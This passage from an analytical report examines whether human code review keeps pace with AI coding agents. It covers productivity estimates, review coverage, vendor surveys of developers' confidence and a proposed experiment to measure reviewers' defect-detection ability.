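The estimates are not very stable. In August, Chen and Stratton ruled out an increase in completed tasks of more than 12%, but the November estimate is slightly above that. The November estimate uses data through August 2026 instead of March, so better agents may explain some of the change, but it also covers a different set of firms.

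By comparison, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of US software developers will grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035. At that pace, the workforce would take about 30 years to grow as much as pull requests did after firms adopted agents. Companies can respond faster by moving people from coding to review, as these firms did, but people who know the code are hard to replace because even a skilled new hire starts without that knowledge. According to Woodruff, someone already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews.

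The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly, even though the amount of code increased. Woodruff, who had previously argued that most teams approve AI-written code without reading it properly, reasonably took this as evidence that review was still working. But bug reports leave out defects nobody has noticed, and the data don't include outages. Firms that pay to have their engineering work analysed may also be more careful than most.

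Other evidence is mixed on whether review is keeping up. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes with any human review fell as output rose. But in open-source projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. However, whether agent-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author.

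Agarwal and colleagues also analysed a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and online discussions about code review. They concluded that AI can make software better or worse depending on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises review. This theory is based on practitioners' opinions and has yet to be tested, but it is consistent with the experimental evidence that the choice of reviewer matters.

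Review may not be the only constraint. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, found that AI tools raised the number of saved code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. The researchers attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, which could include deciding what to build as well as reviewing code.

In Chen and Stratton's model, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. These projections show how strong the incentive to speed up review could become. Woodruff points out that a company can reduce the time to approval with better tests and smaller changes, or by approving changes that nobody has understood, and that a dashboard shows the same improvement either way.

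The supply of able reviewers could also shrink. Scientific American reports a concern that junior developers who rely too much on AI may find it harder to understand the code they generate. If so, fewer of them will become experienced reviewers.

### Why confidence is not detection

Several companies have asked programmers whether they can review AI-written code, which is much easier than testing them. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey by the publisher LeadDev of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Of the respondents, 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

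That 26% is close to the 23% of reviewers above the 50% threshold on the middle curve only by coincidence. Respondents were comparing how well they understood AI-written code with how well they understood human-written code. Someone who understands both badly could truthfully report being very confident, and an excellent reviewer who finds AI-written code slightly harder could say no.

Stated confidence also varies between surveys. In one by Qodo, another company that sells AI code review, 12% of respondents were very confident in the quality of AI-written code before it reached production. In a survey described in CoderLegion's *Developers trust AI code. They also don't trust it. Both are true*, 63% were very confident in the code that AI tools produce. Respondents' skill can't plausibly explain a fivefold difference, since the surveys asked different people different questions. Confidence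 in code also doesn't show that a respondent can find its defects.

Researchers who have compared confidence with performance have found a poor match. Most of the Solana developers, for example, were confident about dealing with a type of flaw that few of them found. One reason may be that reviewers seldom learn what they missed. Only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations tracked escaped defects, and 24% said theirs tracked no measure of code review.

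In LeadDev's survey, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 58% said they understood a change's intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Reviewers may therefore have only partly read many of the changes that count as reviewed.

A survey by Sonar, which also sells code review tools, was less reassuring. ITPro reported that 96% of respondents did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but fewer than half said they reviewed it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). The two surveys may not conflict, since code committed unread can still be reviewed before it is merged. Sonar also found that 38% thought AI-written code took more effort to review than a colleague's. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 55% used AI for code review,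 and 47% rated it very or extremely effective for that purpose. All these vendors benefit if customers believe that people need help with review, which is a reason for caution about how they chose and worded their questions.

### A test that would answer the question

A direct test would use a random sample of professionals drawn from employers' staff lists instead of online volunteers. Researchers would first have to define "professional", and the definition can change even within one survey. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* explains that the Stack Overflow survey asked people until 2025 whether they were developers by profession, but in 2026 the nearest equivalent was whether they created code as a primary part of their job. Researchers should pay participants for their time, let them take part during working hours, and report how many refused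 or dropped out.

If the middle curve is right, about 230 of 1,000 participants would have true detection rates above 50%, and about 14 (1.4%) would have rates above 70%. Even if the researchers could observe true rates directly, their estimate of the share above 70% would have a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. That is large relative to 1.4%, but small enough to rule out most of the range between the low and high cases.

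The code should come from current AI models working on realistic tasks. Researchers could keep changes that pass the ordinary tests but fail stricter ones, as Shen, Zhang and Wang did with their 90 changes to Django. The defects would then be ones that AI produces, not ones a researcher invented. The test of reviewers should include enough vulnerabilities to score them separately from other defects.

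Each participant might attend four two-hour sessions on different days and review twenty short changes in each. Ten of the changes would have one known defect each, and ten would be clean controls, in which strict testing and expert review have found no defect. That allows six minutes per change, which is about what reviewers took in the test-first experiment. The clean controls would show how many false reports each person makes. Participants should not know how many changes are faulty.

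The four sessions would test each person on 40 defects, with a reliability of about 0.76 on the middle curve. That is too low to certify individuals but high enough to estimate how ability is distributed across the group. The researchers would have to remove the effect of luck before counting people above a threshold. Otherwise, the number of people who appear to exceed 70% would be more than twice the true number. If scores on different days correlated at only 0.20, the reliability would fall to 0.50. That would still be useful to know, because it would mean that few people are reliably good.

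At the median US wage for developers and testers of $64.44 an hour, 1,000 people's time would cost about $520,000. Preparing and checking the code would cost extra, as would two important additions. At a few of the employers, researchers could add faulty AI-written changes to a team's own project, with the team's consent, to measure how much familiarity with the code helps. They could also give reviewers security instructions or an AI agent's findings in randomly chosen sessions. The researchers should publish every participant's results for each defect, so that a hospital and a maker of office software can each set its own threshold.
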